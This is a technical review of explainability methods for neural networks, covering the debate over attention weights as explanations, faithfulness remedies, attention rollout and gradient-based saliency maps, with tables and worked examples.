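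Wiegreffe and Pinter's second objection is that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation", so finding another set of weights with the same output doesn't refute the first. They also point out that such alternatives are almost inevitable. A two-class model reduces a whole text to one number, and an average IMDb review has 179 weights that can be adjusted to produce it. This is possible even with three words. If their contributions stay at −3, 0.5 and −1, the weights 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 also give a score of −2.2, although "of" now has four times as much weight as "time".

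Whether this objection succeeds depends on what a heatmap is meant to show. If it is meant to show only the proportions in which the network averaged its hidden states, it is correct, and other possible proportions are irrelevant. But readers usually take dark shading on "waste" to mean that the network classified the review as negative because of that word. If the output stays the same when the weight moves to "was", that is evidence against their reading. Two explanations can both be right when a review contains two damning words, but "was" expresses no opinion, so its hidden state can support the prediction only because it contains information from other words.

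The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. In their revised paper, Jain and Wallace specify that they mean faithful explanation, and they qualify their doubts about attention as applying at least to recurrent models. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that the exclusivity requirement is well defined if an explanation has to show how inputs are responsible for outputs, but they reject it for explanations that only need to be plausible.

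### Four further experiments

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own and ran them on networks of the same design. They first trained networks that had to give every hidden state equal weight. If such a network does just as well, the task doesn't need attention. They then used the attention weights from a trained LSTM to guide a much simpler model that processes each word without access to its neighbours. If the weights identify informative words, they should help this model too.

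The table shows F1 scores (maximum 1), which combine the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. The last three columns give the simple model's scores with equal weights, the LSTM's attention weights, and "adversarial" weights from a network that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to attend differently.

| Dataset | LSTM, learned attention | LSTM, equal weights | Simple model, equal weights | Simple model, LSTM's weights | Simple model, adversarial weights |
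|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Stanford film reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | – | – | – |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | – | – | – |

Replacing learned attention weights with equal weights made almost no difference on the two news datasets, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped them, writing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". This is a fair criticism of the choice of tasks, and it removes the 20 Newsgroups correlations, the most striking in the table. It doesn't remove the gap between 0.44 and 0.67 on IMDb, where attention helped somewhat. Nor does it support using an attention heatmap to explain a news classifier. The test shows that a network can learn the task without attention,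 but a network that has attention might still depend on its weights.

**Different random starts.** Training begins from random numbers, so two runs of the same design produce different networks. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight such networks to see how much attention weights vary when no one tries to manipulate them. The weights stayed similar for the Stanford film reviews but differed a lot for summaries of patients without diabetes. This makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those summaries less remarkable. But the variation also raises doubts about attention as an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter say on their conference poster that attention weights might be bad explanations if trained models can differ in them while making similar predictions.

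**A trained adversary.** To meet their own first objection, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second network to imitate the original's predictions while making its attention as different as possible. The training objective for each text was

loss = difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention weights

where a larger λ puts more emphasis on different attention. One set of parameters now had to work for every text. On IMDb, one such network had an average divergence of 0.615 from the original attention weights, close to the maximum of 0.69. Its predicted probabilities differed from the original's by only 0.022 on average, and its F1 score of 0.905 was as good as the original's.

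A properly trained network can make almost the same predictions with very different attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that this should give pause to anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation" in attention weights. They also found that the per-text search had made the weights look considerably easier to manipulate than they are. For an IMDb phrase that begins "brilliant and moving performances", the per-text search put all the weight on one arbitrary word, while the trained adversary still spread substantial weight over several. But the adversary is a different network from the original, so its heatmap may describe its own processing correctly and doesn't prove that the original heatmap was wrong.

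On all four remaining datasets, the simple model did better when guided by the LSTM's weights than with equal weights or weights it learned itself. Adversarial weights made it much worse on IMDb and the Stanford film reviews. On diabetes, they were better than equal weights but much worse than the LSTM's. On anemia, they were as good as the LSTM's. Wiegreffe and Pinter suggest that a handful of words identify the positive cases in the anemia data, so the adversarial weights couldn't differ much from the originals without reducing accuracy. They were closer to the originals there than on the other datasets.

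This is good evidence that learned attention, on average, gives more weight to words that help predict the label. But a local explanation has to identify the words that the LSTM relied on for one particular review, and these may not be the words that help predict labels across the dataset.

A possible complication is that the weights come from a network that has processed the whole text, so they can pass information about the context to the simple model. Bibal and colleagues describe work by Bai and colleagues on "combinatorial shortcuts", in which attention favours words with no useful content. If meaningless tokens such as A, B and C are added to every document, the network may treat one of them as important for the positive class. The position of the weight can then signal the class even though the token there is meaningless. The guided model might benefit from such signals.

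### Evidence since 2019

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, judged that the reply weakened the claim that attention weights don't explain predictions, but didn't establish that they do. They reused nearly all the same datasets with a different measure, mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They ranked each text's hidden states by attention weight, then grouped all the top-ranked states in a dataset, all the second-ranked ones, and so on. For each group, they estimated the mutual information between its states and the network's output.

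With a bidirectional LSTM and additive attention, higher-ranked states consistently tended to be more informative. The ranking was less reliable with scaled dot-product attention. When the weights were nearly equal, their order was a poor guide to which states were more informative, so small differences in shading mean little. The results support attention more than the 2019 erasure tests do, but the question tested was easier. The results concern groups of hidden states over a whole dataset, and a hidden state can contain information about the output that came from other words.

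The effect of changing attention weights also depends on the task. Vashishth and colleagues (2019), as summarised by Bibal and colleagues, argue that attention plays only a small part when the input is a single text. When the input is two texts, as in translation or deciding whether one sentence follows from another, changing the learned weights damages performance considerably. Wiegreffe and Pinter also note that shuffling the weights affected answers about CNN articles much more than two-class predictions. But a network can depend on its attention layer even if the weights don't correctly rank the words by importance. Attention weights on the CNN task also had some of the lowest correlations with gradient and deletion measures of importance.

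Pruthi and colleagues trained networks on gender-biased data in which words such as pronouns helped predict the answer, and penalized attention to those words. According to Bibal and colleagues, the networks still used the words, but the words no longer appeared in the attention maps, and users wrongly concluded that the networks were unbiased. An auditor who checks for bias by looking at attention could be misled in the same way.

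### Why use attention at all?

Bastings and Filippova question why researchers are trying to make attention work as an explanation. Researchers in this debate mostly want to know which input words mattered most to a prediction, and the implied user is a developer who needs a faithful answer. Saliency methods are designed for this purpose, and they include gradients, methods that pass relevance scores backwards through a network, and deletion. These methods typically follow the whole computation from the input words to the output, whereas attention weights describe only one point in the middle. Bastings and Filippova find it ironic that researchers check attention against gradients when they could use the gradients as the explanation.

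Attention weights are only slightly more convenient than gradients, which take one line of code to compute in common software. Even for translation, where attention seemed the most natural way to show which words match, Bastings and Filippova cite a 2019 study by Ding and colleagues in which saliency methods produced better word alignments.

Bastings and Filippova's argument is persuasive for the goal and user they specify, but they acknowledge that it doesn't make saliency methods reliable. Some of these methods give unintuitive results. Deleting a word can also create an input unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the text is strange and not because the word was important. They also allow that it may be worth studying what attention does inside a network, and that attention may help people do a task. In one study they cite, people worked faster with attention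 trained on human judgements.

Bibal and colleagues give two good reasons to want attention to work as an explanation. Networks already learn attention weights to improve their performance, so it would be useful if those weights could also explain predictions without an additional tool. The debate has also prompted work on making attention more faithful. Neither reason shows that ordinary attention weights already explain predictions. The survey also leaves open how to measure faithfulness, since gradients and LIME, the usual standards of comparison, can mislead as well.

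People still use the 2019 argument that attention can be one explanation among several. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), on predicting which laws apply to a court case, adopts this view but also tests whether the predictions change when the sentences with the highest attention are removed. This is the right precaution, especially when the effect is compared with that of removing other sentences.

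The 2019 experiments mostly tested recurrent classifiers. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about transformers, that parts of a model with high attention weights can have little effect on its performance and that inspecting the weights without changing anything can't establish causes. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) experiments on models that generate text, including GPT-2 and two versions of LLaMA 3.2. It redistributes 16% to 24% of the attention and tests whether the models' behaviour changes in the direction the weights would predict.

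## Ways to make attention weights more faithful, in recurrent networks and transformers

The tests on recurrent networks suggest that attention weights are misleading largely because each hidden state mixes information from several words. Several remedies are meant to reduce this mixing or make up for it.

Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) try to make the hidden states less alike. They modify the recurrent network to reduce the information it repeats across words, according to Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*. This should make the output depend more on the weights, which had no effect when all three hidden states for "waste of time" contributed −2.2. But the state at "waste" may still not represent that word, because even very different states could each mix information from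 several words.

*Staying True to Your Word* (Tutek and Šnajder, 2020) adds a word-level objective to training. Ordinary training rewards only the correct label for the whole text, so information about a word can end up at any position. The word-level objective pushes the network to keep that information at the word's own position, where readers of an attention heatmap assume it is.

### Scaling the weight of each word

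Chrysostomou and Aletras leave the recurrent part unchanged and give each word a second number, s, that doesn't depend on its context. The network then combines its hidden states as

h̄ = α₁s₁h₁ + … + α_T s_T h_T

In the simplest version, the network learns one number for each word in its vocabulary. It multiplies the word's input vector by that number and adds up the entries to get s. If "waste" has the vector (0.5, 0.9) and the learned number 1, its s is 1.4. If "of" has the vector (0.6, 0.4) and the learned number 0.1, its s is 0.1.

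Suppose "time" has an s of 0.4 and all three hidden states again contribute −2.2. With attention weights of 0.665, 0.090 and 0.245, the class score is about −2.3 and the probability 0.09. Swapping the weights of "waste" and "of" now changes the score to −0.64 and the probability to 0.35. The weights matter even though the hidden states are identical, because s brings back information about the individual words.

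Chrysostomou and Aletras tested this on five text classification datasets, including film reviews, news and hospital notes. They repeated Serrano and Smith's ranking test but deleted words instead of attention weights. They ranked the words either by attention weight or by the weight multiplied by its gradient. The table gives the average share of words they had to delete to change the predicted class, so lower is better.

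| Network | Attention | Attention, with scaling | Attention × gradient | Attention × gradient, with scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM) | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Convolutional | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Each word processed separately | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| BERT (a transformer) | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.29 |

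Scaling improved the ordinary attention ranking only a little in recurrent networks and not at all in the convolutional and word-by-word ones. When Chrysostomou and Aletras deleted only the top-ranked word, scaling made the LSTM's attention ranking worse, lowering the share of changed predictions from 6.2% to 4.8%. This is understandable, because a heatmap of the attention weights leaves out s. When they ranked words by the attention weight times the gradient, which includes s, scaling raised the share from 8.3% to 12.8%. For the LSTM and GRU, multiplying by the gradient also helped slightly more than scaling alone, and it requires no retraining.

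The simplest version never lowered the F1 score by more than 0.02, and it raised the LSTM's score on short film reviews from 0.76 to 0.79. But in one setting, a version with a separate number for each entry of the word vector lowered BERT's score on those reviews from 0.91 to 0.85.

However, scaling changes the network, and some of the gain may come from predictions that are easier to overturn. Chrysostomou and Aletras found that word deletion and two gradient methods also needed fewer deletions on the scaled networks in most cases. Scaled attention beat these methods in 40 of 50 comparisons, but they ran the other methods on unscaled networks in those comparisons. The evidence for better rankings would be stronger if they had run every method on the same network. It is also limited to classification, since they left tasks such as translation for future work.

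### A model that keeps its inputs apart

Another solution is to build a model that doesn't mix its inputs before attention. *CVTA* (Joshi and Hauskrecht, 2026) predicts the next measurements in irregular time series, such as a hospital patient's vital signs and laboratory results. For each variable, the model stores the latest value, the time since that measurement and the recent slope. Attention then combines the variables, and each weight applies to information from one variable only. This simple design didn't reduce accuracy on the Physionet hospital data, where it had the lowest squared error of 14 models.

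Joshi and Hauskrecht tested the weights on the same data, which has 37 variables. They erased the three largest weights for each prediction, as Serrano and Smith had done with single weights. The mean squared error rose by 0.0417 from a baseline of about 0.0023, to roughly 19 times its original size. Erasing the three smallest weights lowered it by only about 0.00001. The effect varied a lot between variables. The error for sodium rose from 0.0010 to 0.0479, but the error for the liver enzyme ALT rose only from 0.0025 to 0.0036.

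Joshi and Hauskrecht conclude that the weights are faithful. Their result does show that the model depends heavily on the variables with the largest weights, but the test is easy to pass. If the smallest weights are close to zero, removing them can't change the average much, whichever variables they apply to. A harder test would check whether the variables ranked highest by another method, such as one based on gradients, matter more. Joshi and Hauskrecht also removed weights rather than measurements, and they report this test for only one dataset.

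The attention weights also explain only part of each prediction, because the model adds its attention outputs to the last observed value. In one example, a patient's last lactate measurement was 16.96 and the model predicted 21.33. The attention outputs added the difference of 4.37, and bicarbonate had the largest weight in the attention over recent values, at 0.22. A list of attention weights doesn't show the 16.96 that came from the last measurement.

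### Many layers of attention

A transformer has no recurrent part, so positions exchange information only through attention. Its attention weights can still be hard to interpret because there are far more of them than in a recurrent network. Each layer has several attention heads, which compute separate sets of weights over the same positions. Vision transformers cut an image into patches and process them like words. A common model, ViT-B/16, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. It divides a 224 × 224 image into 196 patches and adds an extra position whose final vector goes to the classifier. In each head, every position has a weight for every position, including itself, so one image produces about 5.6 million attention weights.

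The weights in later layers also apply to vectors that earlier layers have mixed, just as the weights in a recurrent classifier apply to mixed hidden states. Some information bypasses attention through residual connections, which add each layer's input to its attention output, so a position can keep its information even if it gives itself no weight. A feed-forward network then transforms each position's vector, and the attention weights don't reflect this transformation.

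Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, combines the layers into one map. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, give the calculation. For each layer, it averages the heads into one matrix A, then allows for the bypass by mixing A equally with the identity matrix I, in which each position gives all its weight to itself:

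Â = 0.5 × A + 0.5 × I

It then multiplies the matrices, with later layers on the left. For two layers, the rollout is R = Â₂Â₁.

Suppose a two-layer transformer processes "not good" and classifies it from the final vector at "good". Each cell in the table gives the weights on "not" and "good", in that order.

| Position | Layer 1, A | Layer 1, Â | Layer 2, A | Layer 2, Â | Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
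| not | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.68, 0.32 |
| good | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.44, 0.56 |

The weight of "not" in the final vector is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.44. The second term is larger and represents information that moved from "not" to "good" in the first layer. A heatmap of the second layer alone would show a weight of only 0.2 for "not".

Rollout makes the rough assumptions that all heads are equally important and that half of the information always bypasses attention. It also ignores the feed-forward networks and the content of the vectors. Its scores don't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it, and they are the same for every class, so a photograph of a dog and a cat gets the same map for "dog" as for "cat". Rollout can't be used on some transformers, such as Swin, which limits attention to small windows and has no summary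 position from which to take the map.

### Gradients, relevance and filtering

Gradients can make the map specific to a class. Before combining the layers, one can multiply each attention weight by its gradient, the rate at which the class score changes with that weight. If two patches have weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and gradients of 0.1 and 0.5, the products are 0.06 and 0.20, so the second patch becomes more important.

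Chefer and colleagues (2021) multiply the gradients by relevance scores instead of by the attention weights. To compute these scores, they pass the class score backwards through the network, using a rule at each layer to divide it among the layer's inputs. The relevance scores can therefore reflect parts of the network outside attention. If the two patches had relevance scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the products would be 0.09 and 0.05, and the first patch would again be more important. The method then averages the heads and combines the layers as in rollout.

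Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, think that averaging the heads blurs useful patterns. They combine the layers separately for each head, then keep only values at least K standard deviations above the head's mean. For the values 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.30, the mean is 0.10 and the standard deviation is about 0.12, so with K = 1 only 0.30 remains. A second version first multiplies the weights by their gradients.

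They compared these maps on photographs of Mexican buildings and on 1,000 everyday scenes. Their deletion test removed the highest-ranked pixels first and tracked the model's output, so a lower score is better. They also compared the maps with records of where people looked or pointed with a mouse.

| Method | Deletion, buildings | Deletion, scenes | Correlation with people, buildings | Correlation with people, scenes | Seconds per image |
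|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.345 | 0.324 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.011 |
| Filtered rollout | 0.323 | 0.323 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.012 |
| Rollout with gradients | 0.296 | 0.323 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.043 |
| Gradients × relevance (Chefer and colleagues) | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.182 |
| Filtered rollout with gradients | 0.282 | 0.321 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.030 |

Filtering and gradients both improved the deletion scores on the buildings. On the scenes, all five methods had almost the same deletion score, although their agreement with people differed considerably. Filtering can therefore make a map more plausible without making it measurably more faithful. Ayyar and colleagues value plausibility in its own right, but it doesn't help a developer who needs to know which pixels the network used. Another deletion score, for which higher is better, gave a clearer result on 5,000 ImageNet photographs.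 Filtered rollout with gradients scored 8.33, a newer relevance method 8.69 and random maps 0.02.

### Training heatmaps against masks

Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, change the network's training so that its heatmaps fall on the right object. What they call attention is a Grad-CAM heatmap, which comes from gradients and feature maps, so their results don't directly concern attention weights. They use segmentation masks, which mark the pixels belonging to the object, and add a term to the training objective:

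loss = classification loss + λ × (mean heat outside the mask − mean heat inside it)

The added term is −0.5λ when the heatmap's mean is 0.2 outside the mask and 0.7 inside, and +0.5λ when those values are swapped. The method adds no computation when the network makes predictions.

Hundal and colleagues trained six types of network on breast ultrasound images, pets and flowers. For comparison, they trained the same networks with rougher target regions from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The vision transformer's heatmaps for pets overlapped 80% with the masks, compared with 3% under the CLIP-based training. The masks were the training target, so this is unsurprising, and the deletion results are more informative. Across all networks and datasets, the area under the confidence curve was 39% lower when the researchers removed the most important pixels first, and 35% higher when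 they inserted them first. But as with word scaling, the networks being compared were trained differently, so these figures don't isolate the quality of the heatmaps.

Average accuracy was higher than with ordinary training in 16 of the 18 combinations of network and dataset, though the vision transformer's accuracy on pets fell from 86.6% to 84.0%. Hundal and colleagues also trained agents to play four scenarios of the video game *Doom*. The heatmaps overlapped better with the masks, but the improvement in the agents' scores wasn't statistically significant. Someone also has to decide in advance which regions should matter. The added term can discourage a network from using the background, but it doesn't penalise a shortcut that lies on the object itself.

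### Other images and other ways of deleting

Jia and colleagues show how much a result can depend on the task and the test. They trained a small vision transformer, ViT-Tiny, to recognise nine patterns in maps of working and faulty chips on silicon wafers. Combining attention across layers clearly helped in a deletion test, which set pixels to zero and in which lower scores are better. Rollout, which combines the layers, averaged 0.211 over three training runs, compared with 0.367 for the last layer's attention alone, about 0.48 for a random order and 0.492 for Grad-CAM on the same network.

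They then replaced the deleted pixels with a blurred version of the image instead of zeros, and repeated the test with zeros on photographs of manufactured products. The table gives results for one training run of each network. Lower values are better.

| Network and explanation | Wafers, zeros | Wafers, blur | Product photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 | 0.770 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 | 0.509 |
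| ResNet18 with attention modules, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 | 0.413 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 | 0.671 |

Rollout fell from first place to third when the researchers used blur. They suggest that blurring a small cluster of faulty chips may leave enough of the pattern for the network to recognise, which penalises a map that locates the cluster precisely. Rollout came last on the product photographs. The experiment can't identify the cause, because the networks for these photographs were pretrained on ImageNet and the transformer was less accurate than the others. But rollout's maps overlapped with the real defects more than any of the Grad-CAM maps did, so they would have looked the most convincing to an inspector.

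These results give little reason to expect an improvement on one task to carry over to another. Jia and colleagues recommend testing the particular combination of network and explanation method, and reporting how the test deletes pixels. They also suggest checking heatmaps against RISE, which covers random parts of the image thousands of times and records the output. But RISE isn't a safe default either. It scored 0.093 for the transformer on the wafers, much better than rollout, but 0.886 for ResNet18 on the product photographs, worse than Grad-CAM's 0.413.

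## Saliency maps from gradients

Convolutional networks usually have no attention weights, but anyone with access to a network's internals can compute how its class score responds to each pixel. In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues used this to rank the pixels of a photograph by their influence on the score of one class. They approximated the score near that photograph as a linear function, S(I) ≈ w · I + b, and derived the ranking from the weights w. These weights are the gradient of the score, with one entry for each pixel and colour channel, and backpropagation calculates them by working backwards from the score.

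Suppose a tiny network takes two pixels, computes h = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) and outputs the score S = 3h. If x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, then h is 3 and S is 9. The backward pass works from the score back to the pixels, multiplying the rates of change along the way. The score changes by 3 for each unit of h, and h changes by 2 for each unit of x₁ and by −1 for each unit of x₂, so the gradient is (6, −3). A real network has far more steps, but one backward pass still gives the gradient for every pixel.

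Simonyan and colleagues then took absolute values, so the two pixels above would get 6 and 3. A colour pixel has three gradients, and they kept the largest:

M = max(|w_red|, |w_green|, |w_blue|)

They also computed ten maps for each photograph, from cropped and mirrored copies, and averaged them.

Taking absolute values discards the direction of the effect, but this can help because the direction may depend on whether an object is lighter or darker than its background. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, give the example of a network that recognises balls. A white ball on a dark background would have a positive gradient and a dark ball on a bright background a negative one, although both are evidence of a ball. They found that absolute values gave clearer saliency maps for ordinary photographs, while signed values were useful for handwritten digits, which are always white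 in their dataset.

Taking the maximum over colours is more arbitrary. A pixel with gradients 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1 gets a saliency of 0.7 and looks more important than a pixel with 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3. But brightening all three colours equally would change the score more than twice as fast at the second pixel as at the first.

### Score or probability

Simonyan and colleagues generated their artificial images by optimising the class score rather than the class probability, because the probability also depends on the scores of the other classes. When they tried optimising the probability, the results were less clear.

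The same reasoning applies to saliency maps. With two classes, the gradient of the first class's probability is

∂P₁/∂x = P₁ × P₂ × (∂S₁/∂x − ∂S₂/∂x)

Suppose a pixel has no effect on the "dog" score but lowers the "cat" score at a rate of 1. A map of the "dog" score gives this pixel zero. If the probabilities of "dog" and "cat" are 0.73 and 0.27, a map of the "dog" probability gives it 0.73 × 0.27 × 1 = 0.20. The probability's gradients also shrink towards zero when the network is very confident in "dog", because the probability of "cat" is then almost zero. A map of the "dog" score avoids both effects, but it can't explain why the network chose "dog" over "cat". A map of the difference between the two scores is better for that.

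### Finding objects without box labels

Simonyan and colleagues tested whether the maps could locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet challenge, which required a box around the object. They had trained their network only on class labels.

They assumed that a map might highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a dog's face. To find the rest, they took the colours of the 5% of pixels with the highest saliency as examples of the object and those of the lowest 30% as examples of the background. A segmentation program then divided the photograph by colour, and they drew a box around the largest connected piece of the object. They repeated this for each of the network's five most likely classes.

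The method had an error rate of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was trained with box labels. It did better than its developers' entry from the previous year, which used box labels on the same dataset and had an error rate of 50.0%.

This is good evidence that the brightest pixels often lie on the object. But the colour segmentation contributed to the result, and some of the errors came from the classifier, which missed the correct class in about 18% of validation images. The test also provides little evidence about faithfulness. If a network recognised boats by the water around them, a faithful map would highlight the water and locate the boats poorly.

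### Three ways back through a rectifier

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to see which patterns in an image activate a feature map deep inside a network. Their deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, keeps one value in the feature map, sets the others to zero and works back to the pixels. At each layer it has three steps:

1. It reverses max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small region, by putting that value back where it came from. The other positions in the region get zero.
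2. It sets negative values to zero.
3. It applies the layer's filters in flipped form.

Simonyan and colleagues showed that the deconvnet procedure is the same as computing a gradient except at the rectifiers, or ReLU units. The plain gradient passes a signal back through a rectifier only if the rectifier's input was positive in the forward pass, since otherwise a small change to that input has no effect. The deconvnet instead passes the signal back only if the signal itself is positive, regardless of the rectifier's input.

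*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) combined the two rules into guided backpropagation, which passes a signal back through a rectifier only if both the forward input and the backward signal are positive. The table shows how the three methods treat four rectifiers.

| Forward input | Signal arriving from above | Plain gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
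|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| −4 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, the deconvnet passes back a strong signal through a rectifier that was switched off for this image. In the second row, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation both remove a real negative effect. Springenberg and colleagues intended this removal, because they wanted to show only what raises the activation. They describe the output of both methods as an "imputed version" of the gradient.

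Guided backpropagation made much sharper pictures. Springenberg and colleagues had built a network without max pooling, so the deconvnet had no recorded positions and failed to produce recognisable structure in the higher layers. Guided backpropagation didn't need those positions. It also gave cleaner pictures on another network trained with max pooling, so the improvement wasn't limited to their unusual design.

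Sundararajan and colleagues show what the sharpness can cost with a two-input network:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

At (3, 1) the output is 1 and the plain gradient for x₂ is −1, so raising x₂ lowers the output. The deconvnet and guided backpropagation give x₂ a value of zero for every input, because the signal reaching ReLU(x₂) is never positive. Someone using either method would conclude that x₂ doesn't matter. Later tests that randomise a network's weights also count against guided backpropagation, so its sharp pictures are a poor reason to prefer it.

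### Hiding patches of the image

Zeiler and Fergus also tried occlusion, a method that needs no gradients. They moved a grey square over a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. A sharp drop meant that the hidden patch was important. Occlusion measures the effect of a large, visible change to a patch, whereas the three backward methods start from the network's response to tiny changes.

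When Zeiler and Fergus covered the dog's face in a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the network's probability for "pomeranian" fell sharply. If the ball was still visible, the most likely label became "tennis ball". This result is easy to understand, and it is direct evidence about the network because they changed the input and observed the output.

Their other examples show why a picture of what activates a feature map does not explain the prediction. In a photograph of a car, the most active feature map in the top convolutional layer responded to the writing on the car, but the class probability was most sensitive to the wheel. In another photograph, the most active feature map responded to people's faces, but the probability depended on the dog.

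Occlusion is much slower than computing a gradient. Moving a 32-pixel square across a 224 × 224 image in 8-pixel steps gives 625 positions, and each needs its own run of the network. The resulting map is also coarse and depends on the size of the square. As with deleted words, part of the drop may occur because the altered image is unusual.

### Why gradient maps look noisy

Plain gradient maps often contain bright specks scattered over the whole image. In the chapter *Saliency Maps*, the plain gradient map for a photograph of an octopus, which the network had labelled "eel", showed almost no recognisable shape. The specks could accurately reflect the network's behaviour if it depends on scattered pixels, but Smilkov and colleagues suggest that the gradient fluctuates sharply between images that look identical. Training optimises the network for correct labels and does nothing to keep the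 gradient smooth.

In one test, researchers added a tiny amount of random noise to a photograph in small steps. The images looked the same to a person, and the network classified all of them correctly, but the gradients for a single pixel changed considerably.

A simple function shows how this can happen:

f(x) = x + 0.01 × sin(1000x)

The function f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) never differs from x by more than 0.01, so over any noticeable distance it rises at a rate of about 1. But its gradient is 1 + 10 cos(1000x), which swings between −9 and 11. The gradient at one point is correct, but it is a very poor guide to how the function changes when x changes by a visible amount.

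SmoothGrad, the method that Smilkov and colleagues proposed, averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × [M(x + ε₁) + … + M(x + εₙ)]

Each ε is random noise with standard deviation σ. In the example, the swings cancel out and the average gradient is close to 1. Smilkov and colleagues recommend a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and found little visible change beyond 50 copies. With 50 copies, a SmoothGrad map takes about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient map, but still less than occlusion with hundreds of positions.

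Smilkov et al. inspected 200 random images and judged SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than those from the plain gradient and integrated gradients. Guided backpropagation made the sharpest maps but often failed on images with a uniform background, where SmoothGrad helped most. In images with two objects, SmoothGrad seemed to separate the classes best and guided backpropagation worst.

This evidence comes from looking at the maps, as Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge, so it mainly supports SmoothGrad's plausibility. Their measurements of how the gradient fluctuates are a better argument for the method, because they give a reason to distrust the gradient at a single point. Smilkov and colleagues also admit that the sharper maps may have other causes, such as noise affecting some textures more than others.

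SmoothGrad can also add noise to the saliency map. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.15, about 37% of the noisy copies of a pixel with value 0.95 will exceed 1. The network never trained on such values. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces some of the remaining noise to these out-of-range samples and estimates their share at up to 12.6%.

The same gradients can also produce very different-looking maps, depending on how their values are converted to colours. A few pixels often have far larger gradients than the rest, and scaling the colours to fit them can leave the map almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues therefore cap values at the 99th percentile.

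### When the gradient is zero

SmoothGrad deals with gradients that change too quickly, but saturation is the opposite problem, where the gradient is zero over a wide area. Consider a network that computes

f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁ + x₂, 1)

At (1, 1) the inputs sum to 2 and the output is 1. Changing either input slightly leaves the sum above 1 and the output at 1, so both gradients are zero. But the output would be 0 if both inputs were 0, so the inputs matter.

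Several simple remedies fail here. One is gradient times input, which multiplies each gradient by the input's value:

attribution of xᵢ = xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ

Suppose a network adds two inputs and caps the output at 1. When both inputs are 1, their sum is 2, so a small change to either one doesn't affect the output and both gradients are 0. Multiplying each input by its gradient gives each feature's contribution to the score in a linear model, but here it gives 1 × 0 = 0. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, almost never helps with 15% noise, because the noise would have to bring the sum below 1. Occlusion also fails if it hides one input at a time, since the other input keeps the output at 1. Similarly, hiding either dog in a photograph of two could leave the network's score for "dog" high.

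Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For an image with a black baseline, α sets the brightness. The image is black at α = 0, half as bright at 0.5, and unchanged at 1. The integral is the average gradient over all brightness levels from black to the original.

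In the example, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) consists of the points (α, α), where the sum is 2α. Both gradients are 1 while α is below 0.5 and zero after that, so each averages 0.5 along the line. Each input changes by 1, so multiplying its average gradient by that change gives an attribution of 0.5.

| Method at (1, 1) | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient × input | 0 | 0 |
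| SmoothGrad, 15% noise | about 0 | about 0 |
| Occlusion, one input at a time | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

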